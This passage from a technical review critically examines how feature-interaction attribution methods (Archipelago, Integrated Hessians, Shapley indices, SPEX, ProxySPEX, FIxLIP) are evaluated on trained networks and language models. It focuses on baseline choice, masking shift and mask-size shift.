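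The method then merges overlapping pairs into one group, whose score is the output with only that group present minus the output with nothing present. This total effect includes the separate effects of the group's members. For example, "bad" and "awful" get a negative score together, even though their interaction is positive because the second word adds little to the effect of the first.

Tsang and colleagues tested the detector on four functions of 40 features. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that it ranks an interacting pair above a non-interacting one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The Shapley-Taylor index is a variant of the Shapley interaction index whose scores sum to the total change in the output.

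| Function | What interacts | ArchDetect | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | products of two features | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| F2 | two overlapping groups of 20, each active only if all its features are present | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F3 | one group of 20 active only if all are missing, another only if all are present | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| F4 | a group active if two features are present and a third is missing, and a group of 20 active only if all are present | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

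The choice of functions favours ArchDetect because the pairs in every group in F2, F3 and F4 are detectable in at least one of the two contexts that ArchDetect queries. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods fail because they are not designed for those contexts.

However, a calculation by hand shows that the exact Shapley indices would not fail either. For a pair in only one of the groups in F2, the interaction is 2 when the group's other 18 features are all present and 0 otherwise. Contexts with all 18 present have 1/19 of the Shapley index's total weight, so the pair scores 2/19. The Shapley-Taylor index gives it 2/190. Pairs that share no group score zero, so both indices would rank every true pair above every false one. The same holds for F3 and F4 if one ranks pairs by absolute score.

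The scores near 0.5 must therefore come from approximating the indices. An exact calculation needs the output for $2^{40}$ masks, about a trillion, while ArchDetect needs 1,642. A sampled estimate can easily miss contexts in which 18 particular features are all present. The experiment is reasonable evidence that ArchDetect finds large groups with few evaluations, but not that the Shapley indices define interactions badly.

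A different function would have reversed the result. Suppose the output is 1 only if three particular features are present and three others are missing. ArchDetect gives all fifteen pairs a score of zero, because neither of its contexts contains this mix of present and missing features, whereas the exact Shapley index gives each pair a non-zero score. Tsang and colleagues assume that such cases don't occur. They argue that for text the baseline token, an underscore in place of each word, is meaningless and so shouldn't take part in interactions among more than three features. This is reasonable for a person reading the text, but applying it to a network partly presupposes that masking shift is harmless.

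They also checked the two-context shortcut on BERT and an image network. Adding random contexts to the average changed the list of strongest pairs much less than adding the second fixed context did. This supports the shortcut only weakly. If interactions are weaker when about half of the features are present, as Deng and colleagues found, adding another such context will barely change the average even if its interactions are different.

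### Integrated Hessians on pairwise functions

The Shapley interaction index did much better in Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*. Their own method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients to itself, which measures how much one feature contributed to another feature's score. For two different features,

$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

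Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues replace these units with a smooth approximation before computing the scores.

One of the tests by Janizek and colleagues adapts remove-and-retrain. Removing both features of a pair would mix their interaction with their separate effects. For example, the only interaction in $x_1+x_2+0.1\,x_3x_4$ is between $x_3$ and $x_4$, but removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ increases the error more. Janizek and colleagues therefore altered the labels, each of which was a weighted sum of 20 interactions between pairs of ten features. They took the interaction that a method ranked first, multiplied it by random noise, retrained the network, and then did the same with the next interaction. If the method ranks interactions well, the error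 should rise quickly. Integrated Hessians and a sampled Shapley interaction index did equally well for all five kinds of interaction, and better than the other methods.

A second test compared scores with the true interactions for networks with five input features. These are the rank correlations for individual examples:

| Method | Products of two features | Minimum or maximum of two features |
|---|---|---|
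| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| Plain Hessian | 0.008 | −0.086 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Both leading methods are far from correct in the last column, which may be partly due to how the true answer was defined. Janizek and colleagues compared the scores with each interaction's contribution to the label. If that contribution is the value of the whole term, the true answer for $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs 2 and 1 is 2. The four-term formula with a baseline of zero gives $2-2-1+0=-1$, because it subtracts the effect of each feature alone. For the product $x_1x_2$ with the same inputs, both calculations give 2.

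These results don't contradict Archipelago's. The labels contain no interactions among more than two features, so the context hardly matters. Integrated Hessians and both Shapley indices also scored 1.0 on F1, Archipelago's own pairwise function. With five features, the exact Shapley index needs only 32 masks. The inputs are independent random numbers centred on zero, so replacing some with zero gives a fairly ordinary input. The tests therefore provide little evidence about masked text, where the replacement may be something the network has never seen.

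### Networks trained on formal languages

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, brought the replacement into the test. They trained small networks to distinguish well-formed strings of symbols from corrupted ones, using three artificial languages:

- **Identity rule:** the first two symbols are the same, and the rest are random. There are three symbols, and a corrupted string has one of its first two symbols changed.
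- **Dyck-2:** strings of correctly nested round and square brackets, such as "([])[]". A corrupted string has one bracket changed to any other.
- **Palindromes:** the second half mirrors the first, with capitals in place of small letters, as in "abBA".

The strings were at most 20 symbols long. The main results are for a single-layer LSTM with 20 hidden units, and transformers gave similar results. Each network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, so Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that it must rely on the rule. If it does, a faithful method should show each symbol interacting most strongly with the symbol that the rule pairs it with.

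Their measure, the average relative rank, compares each paired symbol's interaction with its partner to its interactions with all the other symbols. The rank is 1 if the interaction with the partner is the strongest and 0 if it is the weakest. Random scores give an average of about 0.5.

They compared the methods above with two simpler ones, group ablation and the plain Hessian. Group ablation is the change in output when both symbols are replaced, and the plain Hessian is the squared second derivative at the real input. For Archipelago, they used the group score.

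They also varied the baseline, the stand-in for a missing symbol. The networks received zeros in place of a symbol's embedding, or symbols from other strings. These are the results for the identity rule:

| Method | No baseline | Zeros | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | – | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Archipelago | – | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction | – | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
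| Shapley-Taylor | – | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | – | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Plain Hessian | 0.93 | – | – | – |
| Hessian times input | 0.66 | – | – | – |

No method found the pair every time when the baseline was zeros, but when it was symbols from real strings, every method that uses a baseline found the pair every time in at least one column.

The four-term formula may give misleading results when zeros stand for missing symbols. Suppose the string starts with "aa", the baseline string starts with "bb", and the output is 1 for well-formed strings. With this baseline, the four inputs start with "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb", so the interaction is $1-0-0+1=2$. The network has trained on strings with each of these beginnings. With zeros instead, three of the four inputs start with "a0", "0a" and "00". No training string contained a zero, and the rule doesn't define a correct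 output for strings that do, so the network's outputs for these inputs depend on incidental details of training.

### How the baseline changes what a method recovers

Jumelet and Zuidema tried more baselines for the other two languages. The swap replaces every missing symbol according to a fixed scheme that keeps the string well-formed, for example by exchanging "(" with "[" and ")" with "]". The last four rows use fillers drawn at random: independently, independently but with frequencies that depend on the position, jointly for all the missing positions, or so that they fit the remaining symbols.

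| Baseline | Dyck-2, group ablation | Dyck-2, Shapley interaction | Dyck-2, Integrated Hessians | Palindromes, Shapley interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.684 | 0.555 | 0.591 | 0.472 |
| Swap | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.837 | 0.933 |
| Well-formed strings | 0.916 | 0.921 | 0.723 | 1.000 |
| Corrupted strings | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.665 | 0.892 |
| Independent fillers | 0.822 | 0.876 | – | 0.804 |
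| Independent, by position | 0.821 | 0.885 | – | 0.817 |
| Joint fillers | 0.938 | 0.923 | – | 1.000 |
| Fillers that fit the rest | 0.956 | 0.989 | – | 1.000 |

Changing only the baseline takes the Shapley interaction index from near chance to perfect on the same bracket network. The Shapley-Taylor index behaves almost identically. This is the clearest evidence so far that an unfamiliar replacement can hide an interaction that a network uses. A researcher who had tried only a zero baseline might have blamed the index, or concluded that the network hadn't learned to match brackets.

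Even here, some inputs are less familiar to the networks than others. The networks trained on corrupted strings like those made by swapping one bracket, but never on strings with several errors, which result from swapping several brackets from different pairs. The networks evidently handled strings with several errors well enough for the index to work.

The high scores for fillers that fit the rest of the string are harder to interpret because, as earlier examples showed, on-manifold values can include an interaction that exists only in the data. A network with perfect accuracy follows the same rule as its data, so this test can't show whether a method found the rule in the network or in the fillers. A control would be a network trained on the same strings to do something else, such as count the square brackets. If a method still paired the matching brackets, the fillers would be responsible.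 Information from the fillers can't explain all of the improvement over zeros, though, because the Shapley interaction index still scored 0.876 with independent fillers, which carry no information about which brackets match.

Group ablation's perfect score also needs careful interpretation. Swapping both brackets in "()" keeps the string well-formed, whereas swapping two brackets from different pairs usually breaks it. Matching brackets therefore change the output least, so they can rank first only if the sign is reversed, for example if the output is the network's score for "corrupted". Group ablation then finds the pair because swapping both brackets keeps the string well-formed, and it could easily fail with a baseline that actually removes information.

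A method can score poorly even if it runs the network only on familiar inputs. The plain Hessian uses only the real string, yet it scored 0.413 on brackets and 0.523 on palindromes, probably because small changes to the input hardly affect the output of a very confident network. Archipelago scored at most 0.554 on brackets, whatever the baseline. Its group score depends on strings in which everything but one pair has been replaced, and it counts separate effects as well as interactions.

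Jumelet and Zuidema could test the role of masking shift directly by training the same networks on strings with some symbols replaced by zeros, keeping the original labels. The output for a partial string would then reflect how likely it is to be well-formed. If zeros then worked as well as real symbols, the networks' unfamiliarity with zeros caused the earlier failure, whereas if zeros still failed, the cause would be the information they leave out.

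### What perfect accuracy guarantees

The test depends on the claim that only the rule allows perfect accuracy. This is convincing for the identity rule, because nothing else distinguishes the two classes, but it isn't quite right for brackets. A well-formed string has as many "(" as ")" and as many "[" as "]". Changing a single bracket to any other makes at least one of these pairs of counts unequal, so a network that only counted brackets and ignored their order would also score 100%.

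The results suggest that the networks did more than count brackets. In "()()", a counting network treats both closing brackets alike, so the first "(" interacts equally with each under the swap. No method could then consistently rank the correct partner first, yet the Shapley interaction index did so for essentially every bracket. This is good evidence of matching, but it comes from one of the methods under test. Testing the networks on corrupted strings with the right counts but the wrong order, such as "([)]", would have established the known answer independently of those methods.

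### A case study on a language model

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They kept only sentences of at most 14 tokens so that they could compute the Shapley indices exactly, using at most 16,384 masks. They used dependency trees in place of a known rule. A parsing program linked each word to its parent, the word it depends on grammatically, and they checked whether the interaction between the two ranked high.

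| Method | Zeros | Padding token | Independent fillers | Joint fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

The baselines rank in roughly the reverse order here. Zeros were the worst choice for the Shapley indices on brackets and palindromes but are now the best, while group ablation with joint fillers does no better than chance. Jumelet and Zuidema infer that zeros are a better neutral value for RoBERTa. They also suggest that results on formal languages may not predict results on natural ones, or that the model may rely on dependency structure less than expected. They call the wider difficulty the Attribution Generalisation problem.

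The inference about zeros is weak, because agreement with a parser is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Parents are also often close by: in "I mixed the sugar into the butter", three of the six words with a parent are next to it. A method that favoured neighbouring words would therefore beat chance, and comparing the scores with that method's would show how much of the 0.7 reflects grammar.

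Random fillers may have failed for a reason specific to the task. Replacing any two words in a sentence with random ones usually makes it unacceptable, so the output is low for nearly every pair. The baselines did not include RoBERTa's mask token, the only replacement that its pretraining prepared it for.

### From brackets to large language models

The ranking of baselines differs between these networks and RoBERTa, so there is little reason to expect it to hold for a much larger model. The swap works because brackets come in two interchangeable types, and no such swap exists for "never" in a film review. Jumelet and Zuidema could use fillers that fit the rest of the input because they could generate every string of the language up to a certain length, which nobody can do for English.

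Large models also lack a single correct rule, because a prompt can support an answer through grammar, facts and stock phrases at once, and two equally accurate models may combine them differently. Kang and colleagues say that an earlier general method, by Tsai and colleagues, can handle at most about twenty features, so longer prompts require approximations. The gap between the exact indices and Archipelago's reported scores shows how badly an approximation can misrepresent an index.

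The warning that the choice of baseline can hide an interaction does carry over, and so does an easy precaution, repeating the analysis with several baselines. Disagreement between the results is a reason for caution, though agreement doesn't prove that any of the baselines is right.

### Planted interactions in recent benchmarks

Newer benchmarks fill some of the gaps in this design. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) runs every synthetic test twice, on tables of eight numerical features. In the first run, the explanation method is applied to the true function, so any error comes from the method. In the second, it is applied to a random forest, a boosted-tree model or a neural network fitted to noisy samples from that function, so errors can also come from the model, which may have learned interactions that the function doesn't contain. In one scenario, two of the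 features have a correlation of 0.8.

The formal-language tests include only the second kind of run. The first kind would replace the network with a program that checks brackets. That program could check the strings produced by the swap and the random fillers, but it has no output for a string containing zeros, so there was no correct answer to compare with the networks' answers for those strings.

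*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) starts from the answers that Llama 3 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 8B give to prompts describing a persona. It uses them to build datasets in which attributes of the persona, such as gender identity and sexual orientation, have separate effects but no interaction. It then plants interactions by shifting the answers for chosen combinations of attributes by a known amount. When no interaction is planted, any interaction a method reports is a false positive. Ranking tests like Jumelet and Zuidema's can't measure false positives, because a ranking always puts some pair first.

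This benchmark uses current models, but the effect is planted in the recorded answers, not in the models. The personas are complete descriptions, so the benchmark involves no masking shift. It therefore tests whether an audit can detect an interaction statistically.

A protocol for single features is closer to what is needed for masked text. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, Bastings and colleagues plant known shortcut words in a classifier's training text, verify that the trained model uses them, and check whether attribution methods rank them near the top. Researchers could test interaction methods in the same way by planting two rare words that determine the label only when they occur together. They could confirm that the model had learned the combination by testing it on complete texts with both words, one or neither. They could then compare blanks, mask tokens and natural fillers on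 ordinary long reviews, where the right answer is known for that one pair and the rest of the text is as varied as real language.

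## Tests of interaction methods on trained language models

Except for such planted pairs, nobody knows which groups of words in a long prompt interact. Researchers therefore test interaction methods on trained models mainly by checking whether the method's surrogate predicts the model's output on masked text. These tests differ in how much text they mask, and a surrogate that predicts accurately at one level of masking can predict poorly at another.

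### How SPEX searches for interactions

A 400-word review contains about 84 billion groups of up to five words. SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, searches them with about 35,000 runs of the model. It assumes that only a few groups matter, all of them small.

It writes the value function as a sum of Fourier coefficients, with one coefficient $F(T)$ for every group of features $T$:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

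A group $T$ contributes $+F(T)$ if the mask keeps an even number of its words and $-F(T)$ if it keeps an odd number. The invented scores for "never" and "fails" are 0.1 with neither word, −0.5 with only "never", −0.7 with only "fails" and 0.8 with both. These scores give coefficients of −0.075 for the empty group, −0.225 for "never", −0.125 for "fails" and 0.525 for the pair. The coefficients add up to 0.1, the score with neither word.

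The coefficient of a group of $s$ words is its Banzhaf interaction divided by $(-2)^s$, so the pair's coefficient of 0.525 is a quarter of its interaction of 2.1. The Banzhaf index corresponds to a keep rate of one half, so SPEX measures interactions at that rate.

The search works as follows:

1. **Make a small set of masks.** Pick eight random sets of words, with each word in each set with probability one half. Each of the 256 ways to choose among the eight sets gives one mask, which keeps the words that belong to an odd number of the chosen sets.
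2. **Run the model and transform the outputs.** The Fourier transform of the 256 outputs has only 256 values, so each value is the sum of a huge number of the original coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient.
3. **Identify the group behind each large sum.** Choose another set of words and flip it in all 256 masks, so that kept words become masked and masked words become kept. The coefficient changes sign if the flipped set contains an odd number of the group's words. Flipping "never" alone changes the sign for the pair "never" and "fails", while flipping both words does not.
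4. **Subtract and repeat.** Remove the identified coefficients from the sums, which may leave other sums with a single large coefficient, and decode again.

Flipping one word at a time would take 400 repetitions of step 3. SPEX instead takes its flip sets from a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, so the decoder can tolerate some wrong signs. For a review of this length, 45 flip sets are enough to identify a group of up to five words. The basic decoder can identify a group of two even if three signs are wrong. Kang and colleagues use three independent choices of the eight sets, so the total is $3\times256\times46=35{,}328$ runs, including those without a flip.

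### How ProxySPEX uses boosted trees

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs by also assuming that interactions among larger groups of features come with interactions among smaller groups within them. They tested this on 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, using SPEX surrogates with an $R^2$ above 0.9. For each of the strongest groups, they dropped one feature at a time and checked whether the remaining group was also among the strongest. On average, it was in more than 80% of cases.

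This pattern comes partly from using Fourier coefficients. If a model outputs 1 only when five particular words are all present, and 0 otherwise, the coefficients of all 32 subsets of those words have the same size, 1/32. The smaller groups therefore look important even though the model responds only to all five together. The pattern can still make the search easier, but it isn't evidence that the model builds large interactions out of small ones.

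ProxySPEX draws masks at a keep rate of one half, runs the language model on them, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. Boosted trees are many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A tree can represent an interaction between "never" and "fails" by checking for one word and then the other.

The conversion from trees to Fourier coefficients is exact. In the example, the branch without "never" has scores of 0.1 and −0.7, depending on whether "fails" is present. Half their sum, −0.3, is the branch's constant, and half their difference, 0.4, is its coefficient for "fails". The branch with "never" has scores of −0.5 and 0.8, which give a constant of 0.15 and a coefficient of −0.65. Combining the two branches in the same way gives the four coefficients above: −0.075 and −0.225 from the constants, and −0.125 and 0.525 from the coefficients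 for "fails".

Butler and colleagues then keep only the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on their sentiment and captioning tasks. As an optional last step, they refit these coefficients to the model's outputs.

The method has a known weakness, as the boosted trees performed poorly in a simulation with ten random groups of five features and no smaller interactions inside the groups.

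### What stands in for a missing word

The main text of both papers describes masking as replacement with a mask token. According to their appendices, the experiments on language models, including Llama-3.2-3B, used the unknown-word token instead.

The sentiment experiments used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. DistilBERT's vocabulary has both tokens and, as with BERT, the mask token would have been the more familiar choice.

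Llama 3 models can build any text from bytes, so they don't need an unknown-word token. Unless the researchers added one, the model probably received each masked word as the string "[UNK]". A 400-word passage with half its words masked would then contain about 200 copies of this string. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's check, almost all texts with unknown-word tokens counted as out-of-distribution for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2b. Gemma is a different model and the check has its own problems, but there is little reason to expect such passages to be in-distribution for Llama.

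### Predicting the output on new random masks

The first test measures $R^2$ on random masks that the surrogate hasn't seen. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 test masks for each text. Their sentiment data contain 160 film reviews, and they used 100 examples each from DROP and HotpotQA. DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic on a passage, while HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The features were words for the film reviews and DROP, and sentences for HotpotQA. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the DROP and HotpotQA questions, and the value function was based on the probability of the answer that the model had given for the intact text.

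In the table, the linear and pairwise surrogates are both fitted at a keep rate of one half. The linear surrogate has terms only for single features, while the pairwise surrogate also has terms for pairs. A dash means there were too many pairs to compute.

| Task and input length | SPEX | Pairwise surrogate | Linear surrogate | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
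| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| Sentiment, 256–511 words | 0.76 | – | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | – | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | – | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | – | 0.53 | −0.31 |

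SPEX beat the linear surrogate in every row, although its lead on long DROP passages was only 0.04. For reviews of 256 to 511 words, its surrogate had about 100 terms, so it was both shorter and more accurate than a list of one score per word. Where the pairwise surrogate was feasible, it was usually close behind SPEX, and slightly ahead on HotpotQA with 32 to 63 sentences. Much of SPEX's practical advantage is therefore that it still works on long inputs.

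Butler and colleagues used the same three text datasets, with 1,000 test masks per example. In the main text, they name Llama-3.1-8B for HotpotQA and Llama-3-8B for DROP, but in the appendix they name the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 for both, so it is unclear which model size they used for the results. They varied the number of training masks from $2n\log_2 n$ to $8n\log_2 n$, or about 6,900 to 27,700 masks for 400 words.

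ProxySPEX had an $R^2$ about 15 to 25% higher on average than LASSO, a linear surrogate that sets many of its slopes to zero. The gap grew with the number of masks because LASSO stopped improving. In sentiment and captioning tests, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to reach the same $R^2$.

These test masks come from the same distribution as the fitting masks, so the comparison between SPEX and the linear surrogate involves no mask-size shift. But masking shift affects every output in the comparison, because the typical test input is half blank.

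### Removing the most influential features

The second test uses the surrogate to choose $r$ features to remove from the intact text. Both papers define the score as

$$\frac{|v(\text{all})-v(S^*)|}{|v(\text{all})|},$$

where $S^*$ is the mask that drops $r$ features and for which the surrogate predicts the largest change. With LASSO, this means removing the features with the largest slopes. For SPEX and ProxySPEX the best choice depends on combinations, and Butler and colleagues find it with integer programming.

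For inputs with 32 to 63 features, SPEX was about as good as pairwise methods on sentiment and better than all the other methods on DROP and HotpotQA. On longer inputs, it was better than the methods that score only single features. Removing the features selected by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected by LASSO. In that comparison, which used $8n\log_2 n$ training masks, SPEX was better than LASSO only on the sentiment task.

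This is a test under mask-size shift, although neither paper presents it as one. With 400 words and a keep rate of one half, a random mask keeps 200 words on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400\times0.5\times0.5}=10$. Removing ten words keeps 390, which is 19 standard deviations above the mean. A random mask would keep that many less than once in $10^{100}$ draws. With 100 sentences as features, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so removing ten sentences keeps 90, which is 8 standard deviations above the mean.

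The $R^2$ test therefore evaluates a surrogate on texts with about half of their features missing, while the removal test evaluates it on nearly complete texts. Good results on the removal test are encouraging, because SPEX and ProxySPEX chose influential features despite having almost no training data from such texts. Texts with ten gaps are also closer to what the language model was trained on than texts with 200.

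However, the removal test checks only which features a surrogate chooses, not whether it predicts their effect correctly. Suppose that each word of a 400-word review raises the score by 0.1, and five particular words raise it by another 1 when all of them are present. At a keep rate of one half, the best linear surrogate has a slope of 0.1625 for each of the five words and 0.1 for every other word:

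| Quantity | Linear surrogate | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score after removing one ordinary word | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fall in score after removing one of the five words | 0.16 | 1.10 |

This surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.98 on random masks, because all five words are present in only 1 of 32 masks and the interaction among them adds little variation. It also ranks the five words first, so it would do well in the removal test. It could pass both tests even though it underestimates the effect of a single removal by a factor of seven and shows no interaction. Comparing predicted and actual changes near the full text would reveal the error.

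The score also counts any large change as a success, whatever its direction or cause. If a strange token in a particular position disrupts the model's output, a surrogate that has learned this will select that position. Leave-one-out would also be a useful baseline, because it needs only 401 runs for a 400-word text, all in the region the removal test examines.

One ProxySPEX experiment used masking to decide how to prune a model. Butler and colleagues treated the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B as features, switched off random subsets, and used accuracy on 120 multiple-choice history questions as the value function. They then chose which heads to remove permanently. On the other 111 questions, models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with LASSO or with the best of 5,000 random subsets. Although a model with missing heads is in an unfamiliar state,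 testing it that way doesn't distort the results here because someone pruning a network intends to use it in that state, whereas users explaining a model's response to text usually care about complete prompts.

### Why SHAP scored below zero

SHAP's $R^2$ of −6.77 on long reviews looks like a complete failure. Before concluding that the scores are wrong, it helps to compare the masks that SHAP uses for fitting with those in the test. For a 400-word text, SHAP's weights, which favour very small and very large masks, are distributed as follows:

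| Words kept | Share of SHAP's fitting weight | Share of test masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 22% | almost 0% |
| 170 to 230 | 5% | 99.8% |
| 390 to 399 | 22% | almost 0% |

The $R^2$ test therefore evaluates SHAP almost entirely on masks that together carry a twentieth of the weight in SHAP's fit, whereas the linear surrogate and SPEX are tested on the kind of masks they were fitted on.

A second problem is that the surrogate's average prediction over masks may differ from the model's average output. SHAP's surrogate has to match the model on the intact text and on the fully masked text, so at a keep rate of one half, its average prediction is the midpoint of those two outputs.

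In a long text, a small constant offset between the surrogate and the model can make $R^2$ negative. Suppose the output rises by 4 from the fully masked text to the intact text, and the 400 words contribute equally. Each word adds 0.01, so the output's standard deviation across random masks is only 0.1. If the model's average on those masks is 0.3 above the midpoint, even a surrogate with perfect slopes has an $R^2$ of $1-0.3^2/0.1^2=-8$. Adding 0.3 to its constant would raise $R^2$ to 1.

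With ten words instead of 400, the standard deviation would be 0.63 and the same difference would reduce $R^2$ only to 0.77. This could explain part of the decline in SHAP's scores as reviews get longer. Kang and colleagues give a similar reason, that Shapley values are designed to add up to the unmasked output, not to reproduce masked outputs.

Sampling error is another possible cause, since long texts require estimating hundreds of scores. But it can't explain much of the −1.09 for HotpotQA examples with 8 to 15 sentences. The budget was 16,128 runs for examples with up to 11 sentences, which have at most 2,048 possible masks, and 21,504 runs for those with 12 to 15 sentences, which have at most 32,768.

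Kang and colleagues also tested Faith-Shap, which uses SHAP-like weights but includes interactions, on the same examples. Including larger interactions raised its $R^2$ from −19.14 with pairs to −2.33 with groups of up to three and 0.73 with groups of up to four. A surrogate with more terms can fit the nearly empty and nearly complete texts with less error on the texts in between.

The negative $R^2$ values show that SHAP scores can't be used to predict what happens when half of a text is missing, but not that SHAP is bad at finding words whose removal from the intact text matters, which is closer to how people use it. Butler and colleagues still cite these values to explain why LASSO is their only baseline for single features, so their removal test doesn't include SHAP, although more than a fifth of SHAP's weight is on masks that remove ten words or fewer. Reporting $R^2$ at several keep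 rates, with and without refitting the constant, would separate the causes of the negative values.

### Agreement with people and a check on ordinary text

People have marked the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question. Kang and colleagues took each method's ten strongest interactions and calculated the average share of the sentences in them that people had marked. SPEX had a higher share than two methods limited to groups of three, at every number of training masks. In one example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-sentence interaction was exactly the three marked sentences.

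That example is impressive, but a high average score doesn't show that a method finds complete combinations, because an interaction between two marked sentences gets the full score even if the question requires three. The test also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Llama may have learned some of the answers from Wikipedia in training, in which case a faithful explanation could give the marked sentences little weight.

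Kang and colleagues' case study of a puzzle includes a small test on text without gaps. It changes the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people, and adds a last sentence saying that pulling the lever may cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". The model has to say whether it is true that you should not pull the lever. Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 attempts.

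SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence and found a strong interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". The negative scores were surprising because the sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever, which should have helped the model. When Kang and colleagues deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%, consistent with the negative scores.

The edited puzzle is ordinary English, so strange tokens in the prompt can't explain the improvement. The result comes from only one edit to one puzzle, and it supports the direction of the scores for the whole sentence, not the three-word interaction. The test would be easy to repeat on many prompts by deleting complete sentences or optional phrases and comparing the actual changes with the surrogate's predictions.

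### FIxLIP and the choice of keep rate

Baniecki and colleagues compared several keep rates in FIxLIP, their method for image–text models such as CLIP. It fits a surrogate $g$ to the similarity score, with terms for single features and pairs, where the features are image patches and caption tokens, by minimising

$$\sum_{S}p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-|S|}\bigl(v(S)-g(S)\bigr)^2.$$

Baniecki and colleagues note that heavy masking makes images unrecognisable and captions ambiguous. A keep rate $p$ above one half gives heavily masked inputs less weight.

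Because CLIP encodes images and captions separately, the fitting takes relatively little compute. A thousand masked images and a thousand masked captions need only 2,000 encodings but give a million similarity scores. This partly offsets the compute needed for the extra masks that a high keep rate requires.

For each possible number of features, the insertion and deletion test uses the surrogate to find the subsets of that size with the highest and lowest predicted similarity, then runs CLIP on both. This gives two curves of actual similarity, and the score is the area between them. The area is large for a good surrogate and about zero for random choices.

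On 1,000 image–caption pairs, surrogates fitted at a keep rate of 0.7 did better when up to half of the input was missing, and those fitted at 0.3 did better when more than half was missing. Because the model and the replacement stayed the same and only the masks used for fitting changed, this is direct evidence that mask-size shift matters in a trained model.

A second test combined four pictures into one image and used a caption that named one to four of the pictured objects. The score is the share of the interaction weight between words and image patches that has the expected sign. That sign is positive between a word and the patches showing the object it names, and negative elsewhere. Random interaction values score 0.25.

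| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIxLIP, keep rate 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FIxLIP, keep rate 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| FIxLIP, keep rate 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Shapley values for single features | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

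Higher keep rates gave slightly better scores, but Shapley interactions, which weight every context size equally, did at least as well. XCLIP, the second-order method of Moeller and colleagues, scored best with two or more objects but did badly on insertion and deletion. Baniecki and colleagues attribute the bad scores to XCLIP's omission of single-feature effects and of interactions within the image or within the caption. The two results aren't contradictory, because a method scores well on the second test, the one with objects, when it agrees with what a person would expect.

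Neither test shows that a high keep rate helps by making inputs closer to CLIP's training distribution. A surrogate fitted to lightly masked inputs should better predict the model's outputs on such inputs, even if the model handles every mask perfectly. Changing the keep rate also changes both masking shift and mask-size shift, and Baniecki and colleagues didn't test whether the masked inputs were out-of-distribution.

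The lesson about mask sizes should transfer to text, though the keep rate of 0.7 may not. The lesson depends on how a surrogate averages over contexts, not on images. In a text of 400 words, masks at a rate of 0.7 keep about 280 words, with a standard deviation of 9, so a mask that removes only ten words is 12 standard deviations from the mean. Centring the masks on 390 words would take a keep rate of 0.975. By the formula for an interaction's share of the variation, a pair would then need about 100 times as many masks as at a keep rate of 0.5, if the rest of the variation stayed the same. A model that reads the whole prompt at once also can't reuse separate encodings to reduce the computation these masks require.

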